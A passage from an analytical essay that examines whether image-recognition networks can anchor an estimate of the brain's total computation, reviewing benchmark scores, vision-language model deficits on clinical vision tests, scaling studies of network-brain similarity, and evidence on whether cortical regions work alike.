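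Part of the trouble is that "share" can mean how much of the visual cortex a task uses or how much of what vision does the task covers. Storrs guessed that the brain recognises objects only after it has built up a description of the whole scene. If so, a person who names a cup may be using most of the visual cortex, and by Carlsmith's definition the share could be far above 10%. At 100% the factor would be only 10. If the share is measured against a list of the things vision does, however, naming would be one small item and the factor would be large.

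The visual cortex's other tasks might also take less computation than naming objects. Carlsmith notes that recognising more categories may draw on the same low-level features, such as edges, that a network's early stages already detect. If judging depth and motion can also use those features, ten visual tasks need much less than ten times the computation of one. But some tasks, such as locating several objects in one picture, take more computation than naming.

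### What equal scores show

The claim that classifiers match people is based on tests with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In the standard test, an answer often counts as correct if the true label is among five guesses. By this measure, EfficientNet-B2 is right about 95% of the time. Carlsmith compares this with a human score of 94.9%, which comes from one person who labelled 1,500 pictures.

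The test covers little of the list above, since it has no motion, no hidden objects and nothing to pick up. It also covers only a small part of naming. Carlsmith cites estimates that people can tell apart up to 30,000 kinds of object and know about 5,000 faces. Storrs told Open Philanthropy that the number of categories is almost impossible to state. Someone who sees a chair recognises it as a chair and also sees how it differs from other chairs, and can then sort chairs in whatever way is useful at the time.

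Two systems can also reach the same score in different ways. If a person and a network each get 75 of 1,500 pictures wrong, they may have missed the same 75 or 150 different ones. They can also get the same picture right for different reasons. A network that has mostly seen cows in fields may rely partly on the grass to recognize them, and will then do as well as a person on cows in fields but worse on a cow on a beach.

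The causes of a network's mistakes matter because the argument treats its test score as a sign of how much of the visual cortex's work it can do. A network that relies on grass to identify cows may have learned nothing about depth or about where a cow ends and the field begins. Carlsmith says that a machine can count as human-level without making human mistakes, because he is asking how well it performs the task. That standard is fair if the test is the task itself.

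Vision-language models (VLMs) take in pictures and text and reply in text. When such a model gives the right answer about a famous optical illusion, it might have inspected the picture, or it might have recalled what people usually write about that illusion. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tries to separate these two causes by testing whether 15 models, including GPT-5, change their answers when the picture contradicts what they have learned.

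Earlier studies had shown how far a good test score could mislead. Carlsmith reports several:

- Networks could mistake a school bus for an ostrich after someone made small changes to the picture.
- In 2018, researchers showed people and networks pictures of objects, giving the people 200 milliseconds to look. The networks' accuracy was more than 5% higher on pictures like those in their training set, but people generally did better once the researchers altered the pictures.
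- In 2019, networks performed 40 to 45% worse on ObjectNet, a set of everyday photographs whose makers had removed many of the usual cues, than on other tests.

The ObjectNet result began to go out of date almost immediately. By 2020, a larger classifier, BiT-L, had improved on the best earlier score by 25%, reaching 80% accuracy when allowed five guesses per image.

### Vision-language models on clinical tests

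Five years after Storrs's conversation with Carlsmith, Tangtartharakul and Storrs (2025) published a broader comparison, *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests*. They gave three vision-language models the kind of tests clinicians use to diagnose problems with a patient's vision. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were among the best models available in late 2024. The models could do far more than an ordinary classifier, which should have helped them on the tests.

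The models took 51 tests with a total of 1,586 trials. Of these tests, 29 came from clinical test batteries and 22 from a set of tools based on findings in experimental psychology. In some, the model had to name an object. In others, it had to judge whether two pictures were the same in some respect, choose the picture that best matched a target, or decide whether a statement such as "these lines are parallel" was true. The researchers sent each question separately so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. Most of the pictures couldn't have been in the models' training data, because the researchers had generated them or scanned them from materials that weren't online. They compared the models with published scores for healthy adults on 24 tests and with 60 online participants on the other 27.

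The models averaged 69.5% correct, well above chance. Clinicians regard a patient as significantly impaired when a score falls more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy people. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each scored that low on 18 of the 50 tests that allowed this comparison, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did on 16. Gemini scored more than two standard deviations above the healthy average on two tests, and the other models did so on one each.

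The models named objects from outlines and silhouettes about as well as people or better, and recognised objects from different angles. They did much worse at comparing the lengths of lines or the sizes of circles, and at grouping the parts of a figure. They named separate letters and simple shapes as well as people did, but much less accurately when the same letters and shapes overlapped. All three models scored below chance at matching partly covered shapes.

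This is a direct problem for the first premise. If Storrs's guess about the brain is right, people name an object after working out where it is, how it is oriented and what lies in front of it. The models named objects well but could not reliably do those things. A system's skill at naming is therefore poor evidence that it can do this other work.

The results don't show what percentage of the visual cortex's work the models do. GPT-4o avoided a significant deficit on 32 of 50 tests (64%), but the batteries were designed to detect impairments, so there was no reason to include each visual function in proportion to the brain tissue it uses. Some of the scores are also rough, because one battery has only five trials per test. Most of the naming tests were also tests of advanced recognition, so the models may have done well partly because naming suits them.

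Tangtartharakul and Storrs mention another explanation. A study of open models found that the part that processes the picture registered properties such as length and orientation, but the part that produces the text did not use them well. If this is also true of the commercial models, their vision networks do more of the visual cortex's work than their answers suggest.

The tests show that the models' weaknesses have changed. Around 2019, the main worry was that a network would fail to recognise a familiar object in an unfamiliar picture. The 2024 models coped with many such pictures but failed on simpler ones. Tangtartharakul and Storrs suspect the training data are the cause. Captions on the internet usually name what is in a picture and seldom indicate which of two lines is longer.

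Companies have since replaced all three models, but several later tests found similar weaknesses:

- Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues (2025), in *The Percept-V Challenge*, used simple perception problems that need little knowledge or reasoning. People did very well and the models did poorly, and the models' scores fell quickly as the number of objects in the picture rose.
- *BabyVision* (2026) has 388 questions on telling similar things apart, visual tracking, spatial perception and recognising patterns. The models were consistently weak at tasks that children between 3 and 12 can solve with little help from language.
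- *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with children aged six and seven on ten kinds of elementary task, and found that the models were substantially behind.

The drop with more objects fits Tangtartharakul and Storrs's suggestion that the models have trouble representing several objects at once without mixing up their features. That would be a serious gap in coverage, since most scenes people look at contain more than one object.

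Such networks may still be able to learn the missing tasks. Tangtartharakul and Storrs say that engineers could overcome the shortcomings, for example by training on pictures with detailed descriptions of their parts. Many of the line comparisons would need only a short program that measures the lines. Tangtartharakul and Storrs add that people need no special training for the tests, because learning to get around in the visible world has already given them a general ability to make such judgements. The argument depends on whether a network with that general ability would need about as much computation to run as the existing ones or far more, which the tests don't measure.

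A network can also perform better without getting closer to human vision. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) examines whether models group the marks in a picture as people do, for instance by treating marks that are close together as one unit. It covers 30 large models and 15 vision encoders, the networks that turn a picture into numbers for further processing. It argues that high accuracy on the usual benchmarks doesn't show that a model organises a picture as human perception does. This may not matter for a budget claim, since a machine can solve the same problems in another way, but it matters to anyone who takes the score as evidence of what else the machine can do.

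### A video model on tasks it was not trained for

A network trained on video might cover more of the list than one trained on photographs. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this with Veo 3, a Google model that generates short videos from a starting picture and a written instruction. They gave it visual tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. To test edge detection, for example, they supplied a photograph and asked for a video in which everything except the edges fades away.

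Researchers tried 62 tasks twelve times each on the video model Veo 3 and judged the videos themselves. Veo 3 sharpened a blurred photograph every time, and kept a scene unchanged when the camera zoomed in and back out. It showed an object from new angles in 11 of 12 attempts and made a rock sink in 10. It was much worse at some other tasks: it marked out the separate objects in a photograph in only 4 attempts, put shapes into matching holes in 3, and got a mouse through a maze to its cheese in 2.

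In 2019, Robert Geirhos, a co-author of the paper, found that classifiers trained on ImageNet rely more on an object's texture than on its shape. One of the paper's tasks gave Veo 3 the kind of picture that used to fool those classifiers, with the shape of a cat and a conflicting texture. Veo 3 correctly treated it as a cat in all 12 attempts, though the task used only one picture.

The researchers measured performance more systematically on seven tasks. Veo 3 found a legal route through 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. It scored 0.77 on edge detection, where the best specialised network scores 0.90. On visual analogies that required rotating or reflecting an object, it did worse than random guessing among three options.

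Scores that allow ten attempts can look better than they are. When asked to line up all the animals in a picture, Veo 3 got the number of animals right at least once in ten attempts up to 93% of the time. The number was always between one and nine, so ten random guesses would include the right one about 69% of the time. But Wiedemer and colleagues argue that their results understate what Veo 3 can do, because the wording of the instruction matters. On one set of symmetry puzzles, the success rate was 64 percentage points higher with the best wording than with the worst. A language model rewrites the instructions before Veo 3 receives them, and it probably solved some of the tasks, such as the Sudoku. But the researchers found that a language model on its own couldn't reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or a robot navigation task from the picture.

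The study has no human scores, so it can't show what share of human vision Veo 3 covers. But it shows that one network can pick up many visual skills by learning to produce video, including some involving motion, depth and the memory of things out of view. This helps the argument's first premise, because Veo 3 covers more of human vision than a classifier would.

The estimate for the whole brain depends on the network's computation divided by its coverage, so higher coverage lowers the estimate only if computation grows by a smaller factor. Generating video takes a lot of computation. An eight-second clip from Veo 3 has 192 frames of about 920,000 pixels each, or about 177 million pixels in total. If a video model covered ten times as much of the visual cortex's work as a classifier but used a thousand times the computation, the estimate would rise a hundredfold.

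### Things that people cannot do

Image systems go beyond people in several ways. One is filling in 177 million pixels, which the visual cortex doesn't have to do. Classifiers can distinguish more dog breeds than most people have heard of, and image generators produce photorealistic scenes in seconds. Tangtartharakul and Storrs point out that vision-language models have been trained on vast numbers of labelled pictures, don't get tired, and don't have tip-of-the-tongue lapses.

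Human vision may also be less impressive than it seems to us. Storrs pointed out to Open Philanthropy that people don't see sharply, or in colour, at the edge of their visual field, and suggested that the brain may use shortcuts of its own. If the visual cortex does less than it seems to, a given network covers a larger share of its work.

The coverage f therefore can't be a simple fraction of the region's work. The network and the brain share some tasks, but each also performs tasks that the other doesn't. The comparison should leave out the computation the network uses for tasks that only it performs. If nine-tenths of a picture generator's computation produced detail that the visual cortex never produces, the comparison should start from the remaining tenth, and the estimate for the brain would fall tenfold. In practice, this computation is hard to separate because the same units in a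 network serve many purposes.

Nobody knows how to weigh a network's skill at identifying dog breeds against its weak depth perception, so we can't say that one makes up for the other and puts the network about level with the visual cortex. The network's advantage with breeds may also come partly from training rather than greater capacity. Most people can't name many breeds because they never learned them, and dog-show judges can name them with the same amount of visual cortex as everyone else.

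Carlsmith finds the human advantages more impressive than the classifier's. The classifier's advantages matter little for the budget claim anyway, because a system that matches the brain has to do everything the brain does, and being better than people at one task doesn't give it the ability to do another. The classifier shows only that about 10^10 FLOP/s is enough to label ten ImageNet photographs a second with roughly human accuracy. Extending that figure to judging depth, seeing motion or reaching for a cup would require a system that does those things as well as people do, and a measurement of how much compute it uses.

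## What similarity between networks and brain regions shows

Neuroscientists can compare a network with the visual cortex more directly than by test scores, by showing both the same pictures and comparing their internal activity. If a layer of the network responds to the pictures much as a brain region does, the two have a functional correspondence. Researchers have found many such correspondences between networks and the visual cortex.

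A supporter of the thousandfold argument could use these matches to defend the first premise, since a network that responds like the visual cortex may also do much of what the cortex does. If larger networks matched the brain more closely than smaller ones, that would be some reason to think enlarging a network brings it closer to what the brain does.

### How researchers measure the match

Most studies follow roughly the procedure that Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, used on macaque monkeys:

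1. They showed two monkeys 5,760 pictures of objects, each for a tenth of a second. Electrodes recorded from 168 sites in the inferotemporal cortex, or IT, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognises objects. For each picture they counted the spikes at each site between 70 and 170 milliseconds after it appeared.
2. They ran the same pictures through a network and stored the output of the units in one layer.
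3. For each recording site, they looked for the weighted sum of those outputs that came closest to the site's responses. They used only some of the pictures for this.
4. They used the same weights to predict the site's responses to the other pictures, and compared the predictions with the recordings.
5. They corrected the result for noise in the recordings.

The prediction for one site is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

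where the x's are the outputs of the layer's units and the w's and b are the numbers that the researchers fit. The network itself stays as it was. Later studies usually add a penalty for large weights, so that the formula can't simply memorise the pictures used for fitting.

The noise correction is necessary because a neuron doesn't respond identically each time the same picture appears. Suppose 40% of the variation in a neuron's firing is random. No model could predict that part, so a model that explains 30% of all the variation has explained half of the 60% that is explainable. The corrected score, 50% in this example, is the network's neural predictivity for that site. Some papers report it as a percentage of variance and others as a correlation. Squaring the correlation gives the fraction of variance, so a correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about half the variance.

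### The 2014 result

Before 2014, neuroscientists could predict the responses of V1 neurons fairly well, but were much less successful with IT or V4, the area that provides most of IT's input. Yamins and colleagues tested thousands of small networks on how well they recognized objects and how well they predicted IT responses. They chose 2,016 networks at random, 2,043 by searching for good object recognition, and 1,876 by searching for good IT prediction.

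In all three groups, networks that were better at sorting objects into eight categories also tended to predict IT better. The correlation was 0.55 for the random networks and 0.78 for those picked for recognition. The best recognisers predicted IT as well as the best networks picked to predict it, even though the search for good recognisers used no brain recordings.

The researchers then built a larger network with four layers, using pictures of objects that were not in the test. It recognised the test objects about as accurately as a program that identified them from the monkeys' IT recordings. Its top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. The layer below predicted V4 best, at 51.7%.

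The network had more in common with IT and V4 than the ability to categorize images correctly. The researchers tested whether category information was enough to predict the neurons' responses. They made predictions from the correct category labels alone, which did better than chance in IT but much worse than the network, and explained almost nothing in V4.

The correlation between recognition and prediction encouraged people who hoped to understand the brain by building better machines. If it continued to hold, engineers would produce better models of the visual cortex just by improving their image classifiers.

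### Six hundred networks

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) tested how a network's size and training data affect its similarity to the ventral stream, the pathway from V1 through V2 and V4 to IT. They trained more than 600 networks of several designs instead of relying on published ones, which differ in many ways at once. They varied the width of one small classifier from a sixteenth of its normal width to four times its normal width. They also varied the amount of training data, from one picture per category to all of ImageNet or EcoSet, a collection of 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories.

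They scored the networks with tests from Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks models by how well they predict brain recordings and behaviour:

- For V1 and V2, the tests use 315 pictures of textures and recordings from 102 and 103 neurons.
- For V4 and IT, they use 2,560 pictures and recordings from 88 and 168 electrodes. Gokce and Schrimpf fit the weights on 90% of the pictures and tested them on the rest, ten times over.
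- For behaviour, they compare the objects that a network confuses with one another with the objects that primates confuse, on 240 pictures.

They divided every score by the highest value the data allowed, so a perfect score is 1. They then fitted a curve to the brain scores and another to the behavioural scores:

Neural score: S = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^−0.16

Behavioural score: S = 1 − 1.4 × C^−0.06

C is the computation used for training, in units of 10^13 FLOP. As C grows, the last term shrinks towards zero, so the neural score levels off at 0.48 while the behavioural score keeps rising towards 1.

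Training ResNet-152, which is one of their networks, took about 10^19 FLOP, and a version a thousand times larger would take about 10^22. At 10^19 FLOP, C is a million. A million to the power of −0.16 is about 0.11, and 0.55 times that is 0.06, so the neural score is 0.48 − 0.06, or 0.42. The same calculation for other amounts gives:

| Training computation | Neural score | Behavioural score |
|---|---|---|
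| 10^16 FLOP | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 0.47 | 0.73 |

The thousandfold increase from 10^19 to 10^22 therefore adds 0.04 to the neural score and 0.21 to the behavioural score. Further increases would add almost nothing to the neural score.

The lower rows of the table are extrapolations. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that their curves may not hold beyond the network sizes and amounts of data they tested. They also checked 94 networks trained by other groups, including some larger ones that had learned from much more varied pictures. Those networks behaved more like primates, but their neural scores levelled off too.

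The behavioural curve has no ceiling below a perfect score, which seems to support the capability claim, but it rises very slowly. Halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much training computation, and a score of 0.9 would take about 10^32 FLOP, or ten trillion times as much as ResNet-152. Rounding in the curve's exponent alone could make this figure wrong by a factor of thirty or more. Even a perfect score would mean only that the network mixes up objects as primates do.

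Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the ideal network size grows as the 0.3 power of the computation and the ideal amount of data as the 0.7 power. By this estimate, the best use of a thousand times the computation is to train a network about 8 times larger on about 126 times as many pictures. A network a thousand times larger would be the right choice only with 10 billion times the computation.

### Do larger networks become more like the brain?

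Other recent studies reach different conclusions about what happens as networks grow. The most favourable to the argument is *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, by Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025). They trained versions of DINOv3, a network from Meta that learns from unlabelled pictures, and used them to predict human brain activity. The data came from eight people scanned with fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and four people recorded with MEG, which measures the brain's magnetic fields.

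Four of the versions had learned from the same 1.7 billion pictures and differed mainly in size:

| Parameters | Average correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|
| 21 million | 0.096 |
| 86 million | 0.101 |
| 300 million | 0.105 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

The correlations are low partly because they are averages over many small patches of cortex, some of which have little to do with vision. The largest DINOv3 reached 0.45 in the best patch. Raugel and colleagues conclude that larger networks match the brain better, especially in higher regions such as the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain. They also found that networks matched better when trained for longer, and when trained on photographs of everyday scenes rather than satellite or microscope images.

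The correlation rises with network size, but only slightly. The network in each row of the table has roughly four times as many parameters as the one before, and the successive gains in correlation were 0.005, 0.004 and 0.002. A thousandfold increase is about five such steps. Even if every step added 0.005, the correlation would rise by only 0.025.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that the best networks have become less like the brain. In the Brain-Score results they examined, scores rose with ImageNet accuracy until networks got about 70% of pictures right and explained about half of the variance in IT. Beyond that point the best scores fell. They saw the same reversal when they tested hundreds of publicly available networks on recordings from monkeys that had looked at different parts of each picture. EVA-02,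 a 2023 network with better-than-human accuracy on ImageNet, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3, from 2019. Among the more accurate networks, parameter count did not explain which ones matched IT well.

Linsley and colleagues suspect that the newer networks recognise objects from different features than people do. They had asked people to mark the parts of a picture that help identify the object, and compared these with the parts that most affect a network's answer. Above a certain accuracy, the two agreed less as accuracy rose further. Some networks relied on backgrounds or even watermarks. When the researchers trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the match with IT improved, so high accuracy doesn't necessarily make the match worse.

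A later, broader study, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), tested more than 600 networks on eight sets of recordings from monkeys and people, made with electrodes, fMRI, MEG and EEG (which records electrical activity from the scalp). On all eight sets, the match between networks and recordings improved with more training and then levelled off. More accurate networks tended to match better, but the differences became small among the most accurate ones.

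Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of networks. Linsley and colleagues tested ready-made networks, so the most accurate ones also differed from the rest in design and training. The trend lines for their reversal follow only the best-matching networks at each level of accuracy. Raugel and colleagues compared networks from a single family and measured most of the cortex instead of just IT. The recordings matter as well. According to Linsley and colleagues, Brain-Score's IT data include the recordings used by Yamins and colleagues, so several of these studies rely partly on data from the same two monkeys. The 2026 study is less exposed to this problem, and the small steps in the DINOv3 table also suggest that gains shrink towards a plateau.

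On most of this evidence, then, a larger network matches the brain better at first, and further growth soon makes little difference.

The level at which the scores stop rising is harder to interpret, because scores also depend on the fitting choices and the recordings. A score of 0.48 does not mean that networks do 48% of the visual cortex's work. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data can be resolved* reports noise-corrected correlations of 0.95 for V4 and 0.88 for IT with a single classifier and different fitting choices. Gokce and colleagues got average scores from 0.25 to 0.80 with the same kind of linear formula, depending on the recordings.

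They also found that fitting the formula on more pictures gave the largest improvements. For four of the eight sets of recordings, their curves rise towards a perfect score as the number of pictures grows, even though the network stays the same. Part of the shortfall therefore comes from having too few recordings to find good weights, and the score depends on the fitted formula as well as on the network. The linear formulas in the study had 230 million weights on average, about ten times the number of parameters in the smallest DINOv3.

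### What a good prediction leaves open

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that even a network that predicted a brain region's responses perfectly might work in a completely different way. They borrow Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which predicts the position of a mechanical clock's hands perfectly but has no gears.

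Their main evidence comes from networks that classify photographs by irrelevant details. In one experiment, Malhotra and colleagues added a few pixels to photographs, in positions that depended on what the photograph showed. The networks learned to sort the photographs by these pixels and ignored the objects, even when a person could hardly see the pixels. Dujmović and colleagues then compared networks of this kind with recordings from monkey IT. They measured how differently each system responded to the two pictures in every pair, and checked whether the same pairs were similar in both systems. When the pixels were in certain positions, the networks that relied on them matched IT as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did.

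The researchers had to choose the positions carefully to get this result, so it doesn't show that ordinary networks match the brain for such a bad reason, only that a high score can't rule this out. Bowers and colleagues also report early results, unpublished at the time, in which added pixels greatly raised scores on the kind of linear prediction that Brain-Score uses.

Ordinary photographs can mislead in a similar way. A cat's shape and its fur usually occur together, so a network that responds to fur can predict the activity of a neuron that responds to shape. We need pictures that separate the two, like the cat with the wrong texture used to test Veo 3, to tell which one the network uses. But Brain-Score averages over all its pictures, even when the original experimenters had varied them to test a particular idea. Bowers and colleagues want modellers to spend less effort on such averages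 and more on explaining the results of controlled experiments.

They found practical problems with the scores as well:

- Networks that have had no training, and can't recognise anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. Raugel and colleagues later saw this too: DINOv3's average correlation was 0.03 before training and 0.09 after it.
- A network's rank depends on the recordings. One version of MobileNet scored 0.783 on one set of V1 data, which put it in the top 10, and 0.245 on another, which put it outside the top 110.
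- A layer whose units vary in many independent ways tends to predict the brain better, whatever the network's design. It may simply give the fitted formula more to work with.
- When Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam compared networks with new fMRI recordings in 2021, they found much weaker matches than earlier studies had.

Some similarities between networks and brain regions appear in untrained networks, which haven't learned to classify anything, so the similarities can't all come from a shared task. This weakens Carlsmith's argument that the similarities count against a very small share for classification.

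Modellers can answer part of this critique from their own results. The networks of Yamins and colleagues predicted IT much better than category labels did, and they still did well on kinds of object left out of the fitting. The objects also appeared on random backgrounds, which removes one common shortcut. Training contributes too, since Gokce and Schrimpf found that untrained networks' mistakes bear almost no resemblance to those of primates. And when Gokce and colleagues adjusted networks to predict one set of brain recordings, the networks usually got slightly better at predicting the others. A quirk of one set of pictures would be unlikely to carry over like this, although the gains were at most about 0.02.

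Gokce and colleagues disagree with the critique's central point less than its tone suggests. They write that better predictions don't establish that a network and a brain share a mechanism. They regard networks as hypotheses about the brain, and think that following the trends in these scores is a more direct way to improve the networks than adding biological detail. That strategy can be sensible even if the scores are poor evidence that any particular network works like a brain.

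The thousandfold argument derives a number from the match between a network and a brain region, so the match has to be more than a useful hypothesis. But very different networks match the same region about equally well. With enough training, the networks in Gokce and Schrimpf's study reached similar scores whatever their design. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes networks that learned only from fMRI recordings and predicted several higher visual areas about as well as the best networks trained on visual tasks. Even the order of the layers may not matter. Many studies had found that early layers match early visual areas and later layers match later ones. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on activity in V1 to V4 and found that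 the networks could predict this activity without following that order.

If a small network and a large one match a brain region equally well, the match can't show which one's size to multiply by a thousand. The largest of the four DINOv3 networks in the table has 52 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its correlation is only 0.011 higher. An estimate for the whole brain would be 52 times higher if it started from the larger network. Similarity scores are also unlikely to show whether to start from CoAtNet-7 or EfficientNet-B2.

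This matters less to someone who makes only the budget claim, which doesn't require the machine to resemble the brain. But their evidence for the first premise then has to come from how well the machine performs, and the similarity scores add little to that evidence.

### Hearing, language and the rest of the brain

A match in the visual cortex is not by itself evidence about other regions. One could try to extend the argument by finding a matching network for each of them, and there are some results for hearing and language. *The application of eXplainable artificial intelligence in studying cognition*, a review, describes a layered network that predicted activity in the auditory cortex better than the standard model, which treats a region as a filter for particular patterns of sound. It did so both in the primary auditory cortex, where sound signals first reach the cortex, and in the areas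 beyond it. For language, Gokce and Schrimpf cite 2023 work by Antonello, Vaidya and Huth in which language models with more parameters predicted fMRI recordings better.

If this worked for every region, it would greatly strengthen the budget claim. One could divide each network's computation by the share of its region's work that it does, then add up the results, without assuming that all brain tissue requires as much computing as the visual cortex. But similarity scores don't measure that share even for vision, let alone for regions whose function is unclear.

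In the DINOv3 study, the network's activity predicted some of the activity in areas 44 and 45 of the prefrontal cortex. On the left side of the brain, these make up most of Broca's area, which is best known for its part in producing speech. DINOv3 has learned only from pictures and can't produce a sentence. Presumably these areas receive some information about what a person is looking at, and the network has similar information. The match shows that the network and these areas share information, but not that the network can do what the areas do with it. Raugel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Doerig and colleagues that found similarities between large language models and higher visual areas.

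The networks in these studies were also trained differently, which matters for the capability claim. The results for hearing and language come from networks built for sound and text. The hearing results are evidence that training on sound can produce responses similar to the auditory cortex's, but they give no reason to expect the same from a larger network trained on photographs.

Even within vision, how closely a network matches a brain region depends on what the network was trained to do. The dorsal stream, which runs from V1 towards the top of the brain, deals with motion and helps to guide action. According to *STSBench*, relatively few researchers have tested it with natural images or video. Mineault and colleagues compared networks trained to recognise actions with one trained to estimate its own movement from visual input, and concluded that the dorsal stream is best suited to estimating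 self-movement. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* found that V4 usually matched a later layer than V1 did, but that both matched the same layer in networks trained on certain simple tasks, such as finding edges or ordering jigsaw pieces.

### Connections between the parts

Even a full set of networks, each matching a brain region, would be a collection of separate parts. Suppose someone hears her name in a crowd, turns round, recognises an old colleague, remembers that she owes him an email and decides to apologise. One network might match the region that picks out her name and another the region that recognises his face. Something still has to turn her head in response to her name, bring up the memory of the email when she sees his face, and choose to apologise rather than ignore him.

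The usual comparisons don't test any of this. Researchers fit a separate formula for each region and check how well it predicts that region's response to a picture. They don't replace the region with the network and see whether the rest of the brain could use its output. The 2026 study used only still pictures and mostly ignored how activity changes over time, so it provides little evidence about how signals pass back and forth. Linsley and colleagues point out that feedback from later stages to earlier ones is important in primate vision, but most networks don't explicitly include it.

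The connection between two parts can fail even when both parts work. In some open vision-language models, for example, the text part made poor use of information that the visual part had registered. A list of matched brain regions would not have revealed this failure, because the visual part contained the information.

The same models also show that engineers don't have to design every connection by hand. If two networks learn a task together, training can adjust the links between them, and vision-language models answer many questions about pictures correctly. Perhaps training on more varied tasks could produce the kind of control that the woman in the crowd needs, but only if those tasks make seeing, hearing, remembering and acting depend on one another. Learning to name the objects in photographs provides very little training of that kind.

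## Whether the rest of the brain resembles the visual cortex

The uniformity assumption is that other brain tissue needs about as much computing per unit as the visual cortex. Nobody can test this directly, because that would require machines that match the other regions. The evidence comes from anatomy, neuron counts, and animals and people whose brains received unusual inputs or lost a part.

Two brain regions could need the same amount of computing and still do entirely different work. The budget claim depends only on the amount. The capability claim also requires that an enlarged image network be able to do the work of non-visual regions, so its defenders must assume that brain regions are alike in how they learn as well as in how much computing they need.

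### One circuit, many jobs

In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the cerebral cortex repeats one basic circuit. Most of the cortex has six layers of cells. In the 1950s Mountcastle had found that in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch, neurons stacked above one another tend to respond to the same kind of touch at the same spot. He suggested that the whole cortex consists of such columns, each performing much the same operation. On this view, an area becomes visual or auditory because of where its inputs come from and where its outputs go. Nobody has yet worked out what the common operation would be.

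In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, the neuroscientist expects that evolution built brains by reusing and recombining fairly simple, reliable components. If so, a neuron in the frontal lobe is unlikely to do vastly more computing than one in V1. But Erik De Schutter, whom Carlsmith also interviewed, pointed out that evolution works by adding complexity. Carlsmith did not look into the question further.

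The best-known test of Mountcastle's idea comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In newborn ferrets, the researchers destroyed the usual targets of the nerve fibres from the eye and cut off the ear's input to the relay station for sound. Fibres from the eye then grew into that relay, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex. As the ferrets matured, many neurons in the auditory cortex began to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in V1 do. They also formed a map of those angles, though it was less orderly than V1's.

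In 2000, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur reported that ferrets could see with rewired auditory cortex. They had rewired one half of each ferret's brain and left the other half normal. They taught the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and to another after a light, showing the lights only where the normal half could see them. When a light then appeared on the side seen by the rewired half, the ferrets went to the spout for lights. They stopped doing so after the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex. The rewired half could also make out stripes, though not stripes as fine as a normal ferret can see.

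So tissue that normally processes sound can learn to process simple visual signals. But the ferrets only had to notice lights and stripes, which is much simpler than recognising objects. Hearing and vision both use sensory cortex, which gets its input through similar relays, so the experiment is weaker evidence about regions involved in planning or memory. It also didn't measure how much computing either kind of tissue does.

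Studies of people blind from birth or early childhood provide similar evidence in humans. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues found that V1 became active when such people read Braille. In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex while blind people were reading, and the readers made more mistakes, which suggests that the activity was not just a side effect. In 2011 Marina Bedny and colleagues found that parts of the visual cortex in people born blind responded more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words.

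Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that blindness may only strengthen inputs that the visual cortex receives in everyone, rather than give the region a new job. If so, these cases would lend less support to the uniformity assumption. The visual cortex of a sighted person would also do more than process vision, so an image system would cover a smaller share of its work.

Fiez and Stoodley (2024), in *Small but Mighty*, mention that language can survive remarkably well when surgeons remove the left half of a young child's cerebrum, the half that usually handles it. Carlsmith cites a study of patients who had one half removed to stop severe seizures. IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients compared. Many of these brains had been abnormal for years before the operation, so some functions may already have moved. Still, such results are hard to explain if each patch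 of cortex can do only its normal job.

These findings make it more plausible that different parts of the cortex learn in similar ways, but they also make the first premise harder to defend. Marblestone doubts that the visual cortex is best described as detecting objects. It could instead be predicting future inputs and rewards from everything it receives, including signals from other senses. If Mountcastle was right, we would expect to find this kind of general predictor throughout the cortex. But if the visual cortex is a general predictor, a classifier that names objects does only a small part of the same job. A defender of the argument therefore can't treat the visual cortex as an object classifier when comparing it with a machine and then as general-purpose when scaling up to the whole brain.

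### Where the cortex varies

The most detailed count of neurons across one human cortex comes from Ribeiro, Ventura-Antunes and colleagues (2013), in *The human cerebral cortex is neither one nor many*. They cut the right cerebral hemisphere of a 65-year-old woman into 101 slices, each 2 millimetres thick, and separated the grey matter, which contains the cell bodies, from the white matter, which consists mainly of long fibres. Then they turned the tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei, stained the neurons' nuclei and counted samples under a microscope.

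| Region | Neurons per milligram of grey matter | Other cells per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal cortex | 18,000 | 2.3 |
| Temporal cortex | 18,000 | 2.6 |
| Parietal cortex | 25,000 | 2.2 |
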